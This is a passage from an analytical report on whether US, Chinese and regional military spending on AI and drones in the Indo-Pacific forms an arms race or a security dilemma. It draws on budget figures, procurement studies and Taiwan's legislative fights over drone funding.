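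They concluded that security dilemmas were driving much of the region's military competition and could get considerably worse, but that no full-scale arms race had begun. Outside China, governments were mostly making targeted improvements, and spending was rising roughly in line with economic growth.

Applying Wallace's conditions to the figures in the study leads to the same conclusion. China's official budget nearly quintupled between 2002 and 2014, which is about 14% a year before inflation. But Japan's defence spending fell for eleven years in a row before it began to rise in 2013, so the two were not growing at the same time. Vietnam's budget grew fast enough, but China's was roughly thirty times as large. The United States was comparable to China, but it faced heavy domestic pressure to cut defence spending.

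*Looking for Asia's Security Dilemma* (2015) contains Ronan Tse-min Fu, David James Gill and Eric Hundman's response to the study, along with Liff and Ikenberry's reply. The original article raises the question about attack and defence but does not answer it for any of the five countries. Its evidence about motives is also weak because it comes largely from ministers, officers and official papers, and a government that wants a bigger fleet has good reason to call it a response to another country's.

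The study's biggest gap concerns China. The five cases are good evidence that other countries respond to Beijing, but a security dilemma also requires Beijing to respond to them. The evidence for that is weaker, because Liff and Ikenberry mostly report Chinese complaints. When Australia's foreign minister, Bob Carr, visited Beijing in 2012, for example, his hosts told him they were concerned about Australia's military ties with the United States. Their complaint is evidence of annoyance, and perhaps of fear, but it does not show that China bought anything as a result.

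### How much effort Asian states are making

Idomoto is more sceptical. He measures military spending as a share of GDP, known as the military burden, and finds that the East Asian average fell from about 3.3% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2023, against a world average of about 2.3%. This happened while China was becoming the strongest military power in the region.

| Military spending as a share of GDP (%) | 1990 | 2015 | 2023 |
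|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | 2.45 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| **Taiwan** | 5.22 | 1.87 | 2.17 |
| **South Korea** | 4.00 | 2.50 | 2.81 |
| **Japan** | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| **Philippines** | 2.15 | 1.09 | 1.25 |
| **Australia** | 2.08 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| **Singapore** | 4.63 | 3.05 | 2.66 |
| **Indonesia** | 1.41 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

Idomoto's explanation is that China's neighbours do not feel in danger of conquest. The sea separates most of them from China, and several are rich and well armed. Apart from Taiwan, which he treats as a special case, China claims only small and mostly empty pieces of their territory, and those claims have not grown with its power. He also classified 62 incidents between China and its neighbours in the South China Sea from 2010 to mid-2020. Fifty were about fishing, and only one, at Scarborough Shoal in 2012, changed who controlled territory. This is useful evidence that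 China's aims are limited, although a coast guard that drives another country's fishermen out of disputed waters also changes the status quo.

Military burden, the share of GDP a country spends on its armed forces, is a good measure of what the country sacrifices for them but a poor measure of how threatening they look to others. Japan's navy, for example, has to worry about China's ships whatever share of GDP China spent on them. China's military budget nearly quintupled between 2002 and 2014, but it stayed at about the same share of GDP for most of that time because the economy grew almost as fast.

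Idomoto anticipates part of this objection and also compares absolute spending, which grew more slowly in most East Asian countries than in the world as a whole between 2013 and 2023. But the differences between countries matter more for the security dilemma than the averages do. Since 2015 the burden has risen in only four of the eleven countries he lists: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Philippines. All four are close to China and have serious disputes with China or North Korea, and all but Taiwan are US allies. Idomoto accepts that they may be trying to counter China, but stresses that the increases are small compared with the earlier declines.

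Low spending may also mean that countries are relying on the United States to protect them, in which case it is weak evidence of how afraid they are. Idomoto replies that several of the countries are not US allies and also have low burdens. He does not try to measure how much the allies rely on Washington.

### Statistical studies of Asian military spending

Economists have tried to measure these reactions directly. A typical study uses data from many countries over many years to estimate how each country's military spending changes with its income, its past spending and the spending of others. If a country tends to spend more when a rival does, with the other factors held constant, it may be reacting to a threat. If it spends less when a friend spends more, it is probably free riding, or letting the friend pay for its security.

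George, Hou and Sandler (2019), in *Asia-Pacific Demand for Military Expenditure*, did this for important countries of the region from 1991 to 2015. They assumed that some countries' spending matters more to a given state than others', and tried several ways of weighting that spending, including by shared borders, distance and the ability to project power. Free riding was common, and most countries did not seem to treat China as a threat. The two notable exceptions were that countries not allied with the United States responded to spending by US allies throughout the period, and to Chinese spending after 2002.

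Markowski, Chand and Wylie (2017), in *Economic Growth and Demand for Military Expenditure in the Indo-Pacific Asia Region*, found no conclusive evidence of an arms race and found that most of the growth in military spending came from rising prosperity. *China, India and the contest for the Indo-Pacific* (2019) applied a version of Richardson's model to China and India, the two countries most likely to fit it because of their size and history, and found no evidence that either country's military spending affected the other's.

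Other results point towards a reaction. Wang (2013), in *Determinants of Southeast Asian Military Spending in the Post-Cold War Era*, found that China's rise helped explain Southeast Asian countries' military spending, along with their foreign debts and other economic and political conditions. *Sino-U.S. Relations and the Demand for Military Expenditure in the Indo-Pacific Region* used a database of world news to count friendly and hostile events between Washington and Beijing. Military spending rose among both US allies and other countries in the region when the United States confronted China more often. There was no such effect on countries outside the US alliances when China confronted the United States more often.

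That last study suggests that smaller states may watch the relationship between the great powers more closely than either one's arsenal. That would also help explain why George and colleagues found non-allies responding to the spending of US allies. Richardson's equations have no term for the relationship between the great powers. In a paper on military spending in poorer countries, John Paul Dunne and colleagues similarly concluded that even when two states are openly hostile, each one's spending may depend on their whole relationship and on other countries and events, not just on how much the other spends.

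The studies disagree partly because they cover different countries and years. A difficulty common to all of them is that China's military spending and its neighbours' incomes rose together for decades, so it is hard to tell statistically which of the two led the neighbours to spend more on their militaries. A sample from 1991 to 2015 also has only 25 annual figures for each country, and a reaction that takes a decade to produce new ships may not show up clearly in so short a series.

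According to the defence intelligence company Janes, growth in Asian defence budgets, especially those of US allies, peaked in response to the outbreak of war in Europe. Because several governments raised their spending at about the same time, a simple model of these more recent data could easily mistake their reaction to Russia for a response to China or to one another.

For military AI, the most serious limitation of these studies is that they use total spending. A country can respond to a rival's new drones by buying jammers instead of tanks, without changing its total. Even if the US military had doubled its AI research spending in 2020, its budget would have grown by only 0.7%. The lack of any visible link between Indian and Chinese budgets is therefore decent evidence against a general arms race between the two countries, but almost no evidence about whether India buys drones because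 China does.

### An experiment on public opinion

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher controls what people learn about the rival. Michael Horowitz ran two experiments with members of the American public for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). He found that people became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they thought other countries or armed groups were developing them. They also became much more willing to use them to protect American troops.

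This is fairly direct evidence that news of a rival's weapons can create public support for matching them, but not that governments act on that support. Defence ministries know more than the public does about what the weapons can do, and they have budgets to keep to. Japanese or Indian voters might not answer as Americans did, and in China public opinion has less influence over what the armed forces buy.

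### Four checks on a suspected reaction

None of these methods alone can show that one country bought a particular AI system in response to another country. Researchers can come closer to showing this with case studies if they check four things about each purchase.

To count as a response, a government's decision has to come after its rival's step, or after credible news of it. The date of the decision matters, not the date of delivery. Vietnam ordered its Russian submarines in 2009 but did not expect the last of them until 2016, so anyone going by delivery dates could mistake them for a response to Chinese actions that came years after the order. A budget request can show that a government wanted to respond, but not that it did.

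The evidence for an arms race is stronger if the government names the rival as its reason for arming, particularly in documents it did not expect to publish. Public statements can mislead because a navy may exaggerate a threat to get more money, while other governments keep quiet to avoid a quarrel. Australia made fewer explicit references to a Chinese threat after Beijing objected. Singapore avoids describing China as a threat, although concern about China is one reason it wants American forces nearby.

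**The purchase should fit the threat.** The system should match the rival's capabilities or help defeat them in a place where the two countries might fight. Japan's monitoring posts on its south-western islands closely fit the threat from China. A drone that can find its target without a radio link would fit the threat from a rival that is good at jamming. Software that schedules aircraft maintenance is useful with or without a rival, so buying it is very weak evidence that a country is responding to one.

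**Other explanations.** The purchase should be hard to explain without the rival. Other possible causes include industry lobbying, bureaucratic habit, prestige, a shortage of recruits, lessons from Ukraine and a threat from a third country. This is often the hardest check to pass. For example, Japan's plan to increase its Aegis destroyers from six to eight came during China's naval build-up, and the ships would be useful against Chinese forces. But they can also shoot down ballistic missiles, so Japan might well have wanted two more because of North Korea alone.

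## Military AI investment by the United States and China

The United States and China are the two states in the Indo-Pacific most likely to be using AI to arm against each other. Both have the money and the engineers, and each has to plan for a war with the other over Taiwan. The wars in Ukraine and Iran explain some of their announcements since 2014 at least as well as their rivalry does, although in chronological order the announcements look like responses to each other. Congress has not approved most of the American funding reported in headlines.

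### A decade of announcements

In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, began a search for technologies that would preserve the American military lead. Hagel said Russia and China were investing heavily to reduce that lead. Officials called the effort the Third Offset Strategy, because the United States had twice before tried to offset an opponent's larger forces with better technology, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then with stealth and precision-guided weapons from the 1970s. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, put AI and autonomous systems at the centre of the strategy. Their main concerns about China were its missiles, ships and aircraft. They wanted AI to counter those forces, and China had little military AI for them to match.

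Chinese officers studied the strategy closely. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes how their early thinking about AI drew on American programmes, and how their interest grew after a Google program beat a human champion at the board game Go in 2016. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that Chinese leaders now describe the PLA's modernisation as a move from mechanisation to "informatization", meaning networks and data, and then to "intelligentization", in which AI speeds up decisions and makes operations more precise. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon" and accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority".

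In August 2023 the US deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said it was meant to overcome China's "biggest advantage, which is mass", meaning more ships, missiles and people.

Replicator missed its target. DroneXL (2026) cites a *Washington Times* review that found the program had apparently fielded "only hundreds, not thousands" of systems by August 2025, although the exact number is classified. The Pentagon then moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under its special operations command, which some official documents call a "Working Group". PLA planners who believed Hicks therefore had two years to prepare for a much larger force than the Pentagon fielded.

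On 3 September 2025 the PLA paraded aerial, ground and undersea drones through Beijing, along with lasers for shooting drones down. Xi Jinping did not name the United States in his speech. Hicks had announced Replicator two years earlier, but large weapons usually take longer than that to develop, so the PLA had probably begun work on many of them before the announcement. The parade marked the eightieth anniversary of the end of the Second World War, which would have called for a display anyway. A parade also proves only that an army owns a few examples of a weapon, and combat units may not have it yet.

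In January 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy directing his department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy predicts that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade" (quoted in Steckler, 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). The budget request for its first projects gives their purpose as staying "ahead of our adversaries" but does not name those adversaries. Xi Jinping called for an intelligent military system in mid-2026. The timing is weak evidence that he was responding to Hegseth's strategy, because the PLA had already been pursuing that goal for years.

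American officials have cited China as a reason for military AI investment much more readily than Chinese leaders have cited the United States. This difference is weak evidence of which side is more afraid, because American officials have to persuade Congress to fund the investment, while Xi Jinping does not have to persuade a legislature.

### The $53.6 billion for drones

The Trump administration asked for $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, but Congress had to approve the money before it could be spent on weapons. About $1.15 trillion was to come from ordinary annual funding. The other $350 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending law by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes out of 100 it normally needs.

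The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, puts $102.5 billion of the $350 billion in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) under "next generation technology and autonomy". Just over half of that is for a five-part initiative called Drone Dominance.

| Item | Requested ($ billion) | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases and industrial demand | 16.9 | Uncrewed aircraft, ships, submarines and ground vehicles |
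| Counter-drone systems | 14.4 | Interceptors and other defences at more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, container platforms and commercial transport to supply autonomous systems under attack |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software that lets many systems work together |
| Force generation | 4.3 | Operators, exercises, integration and upkeep |
| **Drone Dominance, total** | **53.6** | |
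| Sovereign AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Mainly government-owned computing, from large centres to portable units |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
| Pace-setting projects | 0.5 | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |
| **Total** | **102.5** | |

Drone Dominance is mostly not an AI programme. Counter-drone weapons and logistics make up more than half of it, and collaborative autonomy, the only part that is plainly AI software, makes up about 8%. The purchases may include drones that can find their own targets, but a human pilot can also control a cheap attack drone from launch to impact. Most of the AI money is in the $46 billion for computing. The computing would serve logistics clerks and intelligence analysts as well as weapons, and the Department of War mainly justifies it by arguing that buying chips in small, disconnected batches wastes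 money.

Adding collaborative autonomy to the three separate AI items brings the AI total to $53.4 billion. Only $4.5 billion of this is also counted in the $53.6 billion for drones. The AI total is more than ten times the $5 billion that the US military spent on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, although the two figures do not cover the same things. If all of it were new money, it would raise the growth of a $1 trillion budget by about five percentage points, roughly the gap between normal growth and Wallace's threshold for an arms race.

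Journalists have reported other totals. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that DAWG's budget would rise from $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 to as much as $54.6 billion. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that most of this would come through reconciliation, so the $54.6 billion is probably the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance plus about $1 billion of ordinary funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a wider total that covers drones and counter-drone technology and includes DAWG's share.

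In October 2026, Hegseth told an army conference that the Pentagon wanted roughly $50 billion through reconciliation to build autonomous and robotic systems in far larger numbers. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treated this as separate from the $53.6 billion, while noting that the budget request did not establish whether it was the same money. But the Department of War's overview places the entire $53.6 billion inside the reconciliation request. Hegseth was most likely rounding the same figure, so adding the two would probably count the money twice.

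### What Congress has enacted

By 8 December 2026 Congress had enacted none of it. To use reconciliation, both chambers must first agree on a budget resolution. *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the think tank CSIS, reported in August that the House had passed one with $60 billion for defence, about a sixth of what the administration wanted, and that the Senate had postponed a vote on its own version. After Republicans did badly in the November elections, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged a reconciliation bill "likely off the table". Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion version was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought any surviving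 bill would have to be much smaller and would have to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget.

Ordinary funding has been slow too. Breaking Defense reported in September that Congress had passed a stopgap law funding the Pentagon until 11 December. A stopgap generally prevents the Pentagon from starting new programmes or raising production rates, and CSIS notes that programmes paid for by an earlier reconciliation law receive no money from it. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) announces a bill that would extend the stopgap and provide full-year money for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the main defence budget.

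The Senate's draft defence bill is the best guide to what DAWG might receive. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, Republican members propose $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. The $3 billion is about a twentieth of what the administration requested for the group but 13 times what it received the year before, and an analyst in Beijing could use either comparison.

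The Pentagon can take years to turn money from Congress into equipment. Congress provided about $157 billion for defence through reconciliation in July 2025. Almost a year later, the Pentagon had obligated, or legally committed, only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The committee dislikes one-time funding because of this delay and because companies are reluctant to build factories without steady orders.

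The Pentagon might still buy more drones if reconciliation fails. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June that the department would consider cutting expensive traditional weapons to protect cheap autonomous ones. He compared this to "balancing any budget" (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Such a shift would substantially change the American force without increasing total spending.

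Whether total American military spending grows at the pace of an arms race depends on reconciliation. The full $1.5 trillion would be 42% more than the year before, far above Wallace's threshold. Without the $350 billion from reconciliation, the increase would be about 9% before adjusting for inflation, which is high but below the threshold.

China is also only one reason for the request. The pages on drones and AI in the Department of War's overview mention "lessons learned from recent conflicts" but do not name a rival. When DefenseScoop asked a defence official about drones that fight other drones, the official cited Ukraine. In June the White House asked for another $87.6 billion, mostly because of the war with Iran, including almost $12 billion for drones, satellite networks, advanced computing and similar items. The Senate committee lists China first among the threats behind its bill,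 followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Drone Dominance is only partly suited to a conflict with China, because small attack drones of the kind common in Ukraine lack the range for most of the western Pacific. Uncrewed submarines and a supply network of containers that commercial ships could move would be more useful there.

### What the PLA asks companies to build

SIPRI put US military spending at $997 billion in 2024, about three times its estimate of $314 billion for China. These totals do not show how much either country spends on AI, and China publishes nothing as detailed as the US budget request.

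Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 PLA procurement records from 2020. Their report, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The main uses included intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare and navigation for autonomous vehicles.

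Probasco and colleagues, at the same centre, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected these from a larger collection using keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese text. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and mostly left out robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites.

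Many of the requests would help the PLA counter American strengths. It wanted AI to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, help torpedoes home in on targets, and combine data from several kinds of sensor to track surface ships. US submarines are harder to detect than China's and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. Better detection could also threaten submarines that carry nuclear weapons. In space, the PLA wanted software to work out a satellite's orbit and orientation, detect changes in its orbit, and let satellites in low orbits observe those in higher ones.

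These projects fit PLA writings on "system destruction warfare", a theory that calls for paralysing an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command posts. The US military depends heavily on satellites and long-range networks, so it is an obvious target for such a strategy.

Other requests have little to do with the United States, such as those for weather forecasting at sea and for surveillance and propaganda equipment to use in Tibet. Another was for software to translate Ukrainian documents, which suggests that the PLA, like the Pentagon, is learning from the war in Ukraine. The PLA also wants decision-support systems partly because it doubts the quality of its own officers, a problem it would have regardless of US actions.

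Most of the requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes. They think it publishes such detailed requests to attract commercial firms that have not worked with it before. China's state-owned defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the technology themselves.

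The evidence has serious limits. It excludes everything classified, which probably includes the most important weapons. A request does not show that a company delivered anything, that the result worked, or that a combat unit uses it. The "AI-related" category is broad, including virtual reality and data collection, and the word "algorithm" in some of the space requests might refer to ordinary orbital mechanics. In others, a Chinese term that looks like "target detection" may just mean recognising objects. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by type, so their emphasis on submarines and satellites is based on judgement rather than a count. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement because the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

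The 26-fold difference between the 343 contracts and the 9,000 requests does not measure growth in Chinese military AI. Requests and contracts are different things, the periods differ in length, and the two teams used different methods to decide what counted as AI.

Still, the second study is better evidence of a Chinese response than what Liff and Ikenberry had in 2014, when they could mostly report complaints from Beijing. A Chinese programme to find quiet submarines is hard to explain except as a response to the United States, which has the most of them. The study also shows how the competition can continue, because Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States respond with deception, measures against Chinese sensors and faster military purchasing.

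### Chip controls as a move in the competition

The United States has also responded to China by trying to hold it back. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. It said that the PLA could use such chips to develop weapons and speed up military decisions. Unlike Replicator, the controls were aimed directly at Chinese AI.

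Those who argue that export controls slow the PLA point to its continuing demand for American technology. If the PLA could easily get equally good chips at home, it would have less reason to seek foreign ones. Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA was seeking advanced US-designed chips and using Chinese language models trained on American ones. They conclude that relaxing the controls would help China build better systems for command, surveillance and targeting.

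However, the controls probably affect large civilian AI developers more than most of the PLA projects in the Georgetown data. Training a leading language model takes many thousands of advanced chips. A six-month project to recognise submarine noises needs far fewer, and the PLA could use older chips or buy a small number through intermediaries. In the 2021 study, only 8% of the 273 companies that supplied AI equipment to the PLA were on American export-control or sanctions lists.

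Critics of U.S. export controls on chips, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, say the controls push China to replace American chips with its own. There is some evidence for this. In 2024 Beijing set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and Chinese customers that once preferred American chips now have a reason to buy from Huawei. But China set up its first such fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and already wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers. The controls probably made an existing policy more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers more customers.

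Both arguments can be right over different periods. If export controls deny the PLA the best chips for five years but leave China with a strong chip industry afterward, their value to Washington depends on when it expects a crisis over Taiwan. American policy remains unsettled. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip much more powerful than those the earlier rules allowed.

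Beijing responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, in 2023, and of several rare earths in 2025. The American request for 2027 includes $48.7 billion for critical minerals, nearly as much as for Drone Dominance, partly to reduce the military's reliance on foreign suppliers. These moves are a clearer case of action and reaction than most AI spending, because they are public, name or plainly affect the other country, and follow one another within a few years. They also make each country less dependent on the other, so the next round of restrictions may do less harm and be a weaker threat.

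### The four checks

The table applies the checks on timing, stated reasons, fit and other explanations to the main moves.

| Move | Came after | Stated reason | Fit with the rival's forces | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US Third Offset (2014)** | Years of Chinese military growth | Named Russia and China | Good | Russia; a general wish to stay ahead |
| **China's turn to AI (about 2016 to 2019)** | The Third Offset | Criticised US pursuit of superiority | Good against a force that relies on networks | Earlier modernisation plans; advances in civilian AI |
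| **US chip controls (2022)** | China's AI plans | Named China | Close | Keeping a commercial lead |
| **Replicator (2023)** | China's naval and missile build-up | Named China | Good | Drones in Ukraine |
| **PLA requests (2023 and 2024)** | Decades of US superiority under the sea and in space | Mostly none given | Close for submarines and satellites, poor for much else | Ukraine; policing; weak officers |
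| **PLA parade (2025)** | Replicator, but probably too soon to be a reply | Did not name the US | Partial | The anniversary |
| **US drone and AI request (2026)** | The wars in Ukraine and Iran, and the parade | "Adversaries" and recent wars | Mixed | Both wars; industry; the civilian AI boom |

The evidence that one country was responding to the other is strongest for Replicator and the PLA's submarine-detection projects, but both responded to the other's older strengths rather than its AI. Hicks worried about the number of China's ships and missiles, and the PLA worries about American submarines. There is much less evidence that either military bought an AI system because the other had bought a similar one. The two countries seem to be in a security dilemma, or something close to it, and AI is one of the tools they use in it. Because this is different from an arms race in AI, an agreement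 limited to AI would leave most causes of the competition in place.

The most recent and largest investments are the weakest examples of arms racing. General-purpose computing is useful to any modern military, so the $46 billion U.S. request for it would make sense even without competition from China, though Chinese planners still have to worry about what the computers could do.

### Adoption and its obstacles

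Paul Scharre describes the US-Chinese contest as an "adoption competition", in which both countries can get much the same technology and the advantage goes to whichever uses it better. This would also explain why the two militaries are buying similar decision-support software without either having copied the other.

If the reaction account is right and each country is mainly responding to the other, its purchases should follow its rival's strengths and change when they do. If Scharre is right and both are mainly adopting a new technology, they should buy similar things at whatever pace their own institutions can manage. The evidence suggests that rivalry shapes what the two militaries want, and that domestic obstacles largely determine how fast they get it.

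Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, examines those obstacles on the American side in a Carnegie Endowment study of autonomous drones. Most of the US military's AI is still narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools made American airstrikes in Iran much faster and more numerous, but Steckler judges that this neither brought strategic success nor changed how the United States fights. American drones still need a lot of attention from their pilots.

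According to Steckler, the main barriers are habits formed during decades of American military dominance, slow political and bureaucratic procedures, and a weakened industrial base. Buying more drones would not overcome them, because the armed forces would also have to rewrite their doctrine, reorganise units, change training and rebuild supply chains to use autonomous drones well. Software alone is easier to produce and spread, but it meets the same institutional resistance.

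American companies cannot yet produce autonomous drones in very large numbers without Chinese components, and Steckler finds that no adequate alternatives exist. Hegseth's goal of attack drones "into the millions" therefore depends partly on factories in the country the drones might be used against. Beijing could exploit this by cutting off exports early in a crisis, which gives Washington a reason to stockpile parts beforehand. However, an American rush to stockpile could look like preparation for war.

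Steckler expects that a total war with China would remove most of the political and bureaucratic barriers but not all of the technical and industrial ones, and that by then it might be too late to adapt. This implies that fear of China has so far been enough to produce strategies and budget requests, but not to change the institutions that have to carry them out. Replicator's record supports this. It had a named rival, a deadline and the backing of the Pentagon's second most senior official, but delivered a fraction of what Hicks had promised.

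The Georgetown study shows that China also faces obstacles, including officers it does not fully trust and state-owned firms that lag behind commercial ones. China is trying to get around the state-owned firms by signing short contracts with private companies. Outside observers do not know whether these contracts lead to equipment that units actually use, because they have no record of PLA failures comparable to the one journalists and Congress have assembled on American failures.

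### Safety or gain

Some Chinese analysts argue that calling this competition a security dilemma is too charitable, because both governments want gains from AI as well as security. There is evidence for this view in both countries.

Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies, including advanced chips. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department announced its export controls on advanced chips. The Trump administration's AI plan, as Steckler quotes it, calls for aggressive military adoption so that the United States can keep its "global military preeminence". The United States might need much less than preeminence to be safe from attack, especially since it has an ocean and a large nuclear force to protect it.

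China's government has said it wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it reserves the right to take Taiwan by force. AI that helps the PLA find American submarines would help it defend the Chinese coast, but would also make an invasion or blockade of Taiwan more likely to succeed, because those submarines are among the main obstacles to either. The PLA's interest in deepfakes and software for manipulating public opinion is also hard to describe as purely defensive. Probasco and colleagues note that Beijing has already run influence campaigns around Taiwan's elections.

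American officials would say they need superiority to deter an attack on Taiwan, and Chinese officials would say unification is a matter of national security. Both may be sincere. But if each government believes it can be safe only when it is ahead, their aims conflict even if neither is greedy in Charles Glaser's sense, because they cannot both be ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* derives a prisoner's dilemma from a similar assumption.

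The Chinese argument is therefore probably right that better information about intentions would not end the competition, but it goes too far if it implies that fear plays little part. The PLA's submarine-detection projects and Hicks's worry about Chinese numbers both concern forces that could defeat the other side in a war, and each country would have reason to worry about those forces even if it sought no gain. Because fear and the hope of gain both drive the competition, there is some room for reassurance. For example, Washington could limit what its new systems can reach without giving up the means to defend Taiwan, but it could not expect Beijing to stop buying AI in return.

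## Responses in Taiwan, Japan, the Koreas, Australia and Southeast Asia

Taiwan, Japan and South Korea are within missile range of the states they fear, so if fear of a rival drives purchases of military AI anywhere, it should be easiest to see there. Taiwan and Japan are planning large numbers of drones to stop Chinese ships and landing forces. But fear of China may not be the only reason, since both are short of recruits and have arms industries to support, and there is little sign that either is copying Chinese AI. North and South Korea come closer to matching each other, while most of Southeast Asia has barely started adopting military AI.

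### Taiwan's drones and air defences

In November 2025 President Lai Ching-te asked for a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about US$40 billion) for 2026 to 2033. Much of it was for the T-Dome, a network of air defences that would work at low, middle and high altitudes and use AI to detect threats and speed up decisions. The defence minister, Wellington Koo, also wanted a system to forecast threats in real time and recommend actions to commanders, according to Focus Taiwan's *Lai unveils plan to budget US$40 billion to bolster Taiwan's defense* (2025).

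*President Lai pens Washington Post article on boosting defense spending* (2025), a release from Taiwan's Presidential Office, lists the PLA missiles, rockets, drones and combat aircraft that the T-Dome has to stop. Lai warned that Beijing aims to be ready to take Taiwan by force by 2027, as TVBS News reported in *Taiwan to invest NT$1.25 trillion in defense upgrades* (2025).

But Lai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) does not control parliament. In May 2026 the two main opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the smaller Taiwan People's Party, cut the package to NT$780 billion and limited it to American weapons. They said the government had not made clear how it would spend the rest and that they were guarding against corruption, while the DPP accused them of helping China (Breaking Defense, *Taiwan's parliament passes pared back supplementary defense budget*, 2026). The restrictions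 affected AI more than conventional weapons. Later that month parliament released the first money for American howitzers, rocket launchers and anti-armour drones. According to Taipei Times (2026), DPP lawmakers complained that the rules still excluded the T-Dome's tactical networks, surveillance drones and AI-assisted decision modules.

The Cabinet tried again in June with a separate bill for drones made in Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones* (2026) lists 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 uncrewed surface vessels, for use against an amphibious landing. The average price comes to about NT$1 million (US$31,000), so most must be small and simple.

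Parliament rejected this bill in August and passed the opposition's version by 60 votes to 50. The Cabinet wanted one special budget for six years, while the KMT preferred to approve the money annually because drones ordered years ahead could be out of date on delivery (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap*, 2026). That is a sensible worry about anything that depends on software, but analysts told Focus Taiwan (2026) that a budget fight every year could slow the purchases.

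| Measure | NT$ billion | Outcome by early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Special defence budget, 2026 to 2033 | 1,250 | Parliament approved 780, all for US weapons |
| Special budget for drones, six years | 210 | Parliament rejected it |
| Drone industry and purchases in the 2026 budget | 63.4 | Parliament approved it in full |
| Opposition's drone act, six years | 240 | Passed, but the premier had not decided whether to countersign it |
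| Supplementary request for drones | 55.9 | Awaiting parliament |

Only the NT$63.4 billion of the money for domestic drones was both authorized by law and budgeted. It came 266 days late, according to Focus Taiwan (2026), and part of it is for developing the industry. The Straits Times' *Taiwan passes annual budget after long delay, including drone spending* (2026) gives the sum as "$63.4 billion", but the figure is in Taiwan dollars and equals about US$2 billion. The supplementary request would buy more than 40,000 attack drones in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026). A PLA planner could therefore count anything from a few thousand drones to more than 200,000, depending on how much of the funding the planner expects Taiwan's parliament to approve.

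Lai proposed an overall defence budget of NT$1.1225 trillion for 2027. AsiaOne's *Taiwan proposes boosting 2027 defence spending 18% to a record high* (2026) describes this as an 18% rise, which would be well above Wallace's 10% threshold for an arms race. But Grevatt and Sankar's *Taiwan proposes USD35 billion defence budget for 2027* includes special budgets in both years and finds a rise of 4.4%, which Wallace would have considered normal. The second comparison is better because Taiwan pays for so many of its weapons through special budgets. The growth is clearer over a longer period. Defence spending was between 2% and 2.5% of GDP for years after 2016, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Taiwan's Lai Pitches Massive Defence Boost as Beijing Digs In*, and is now more than 3%. Lai wants it to reach 5% by 2030.

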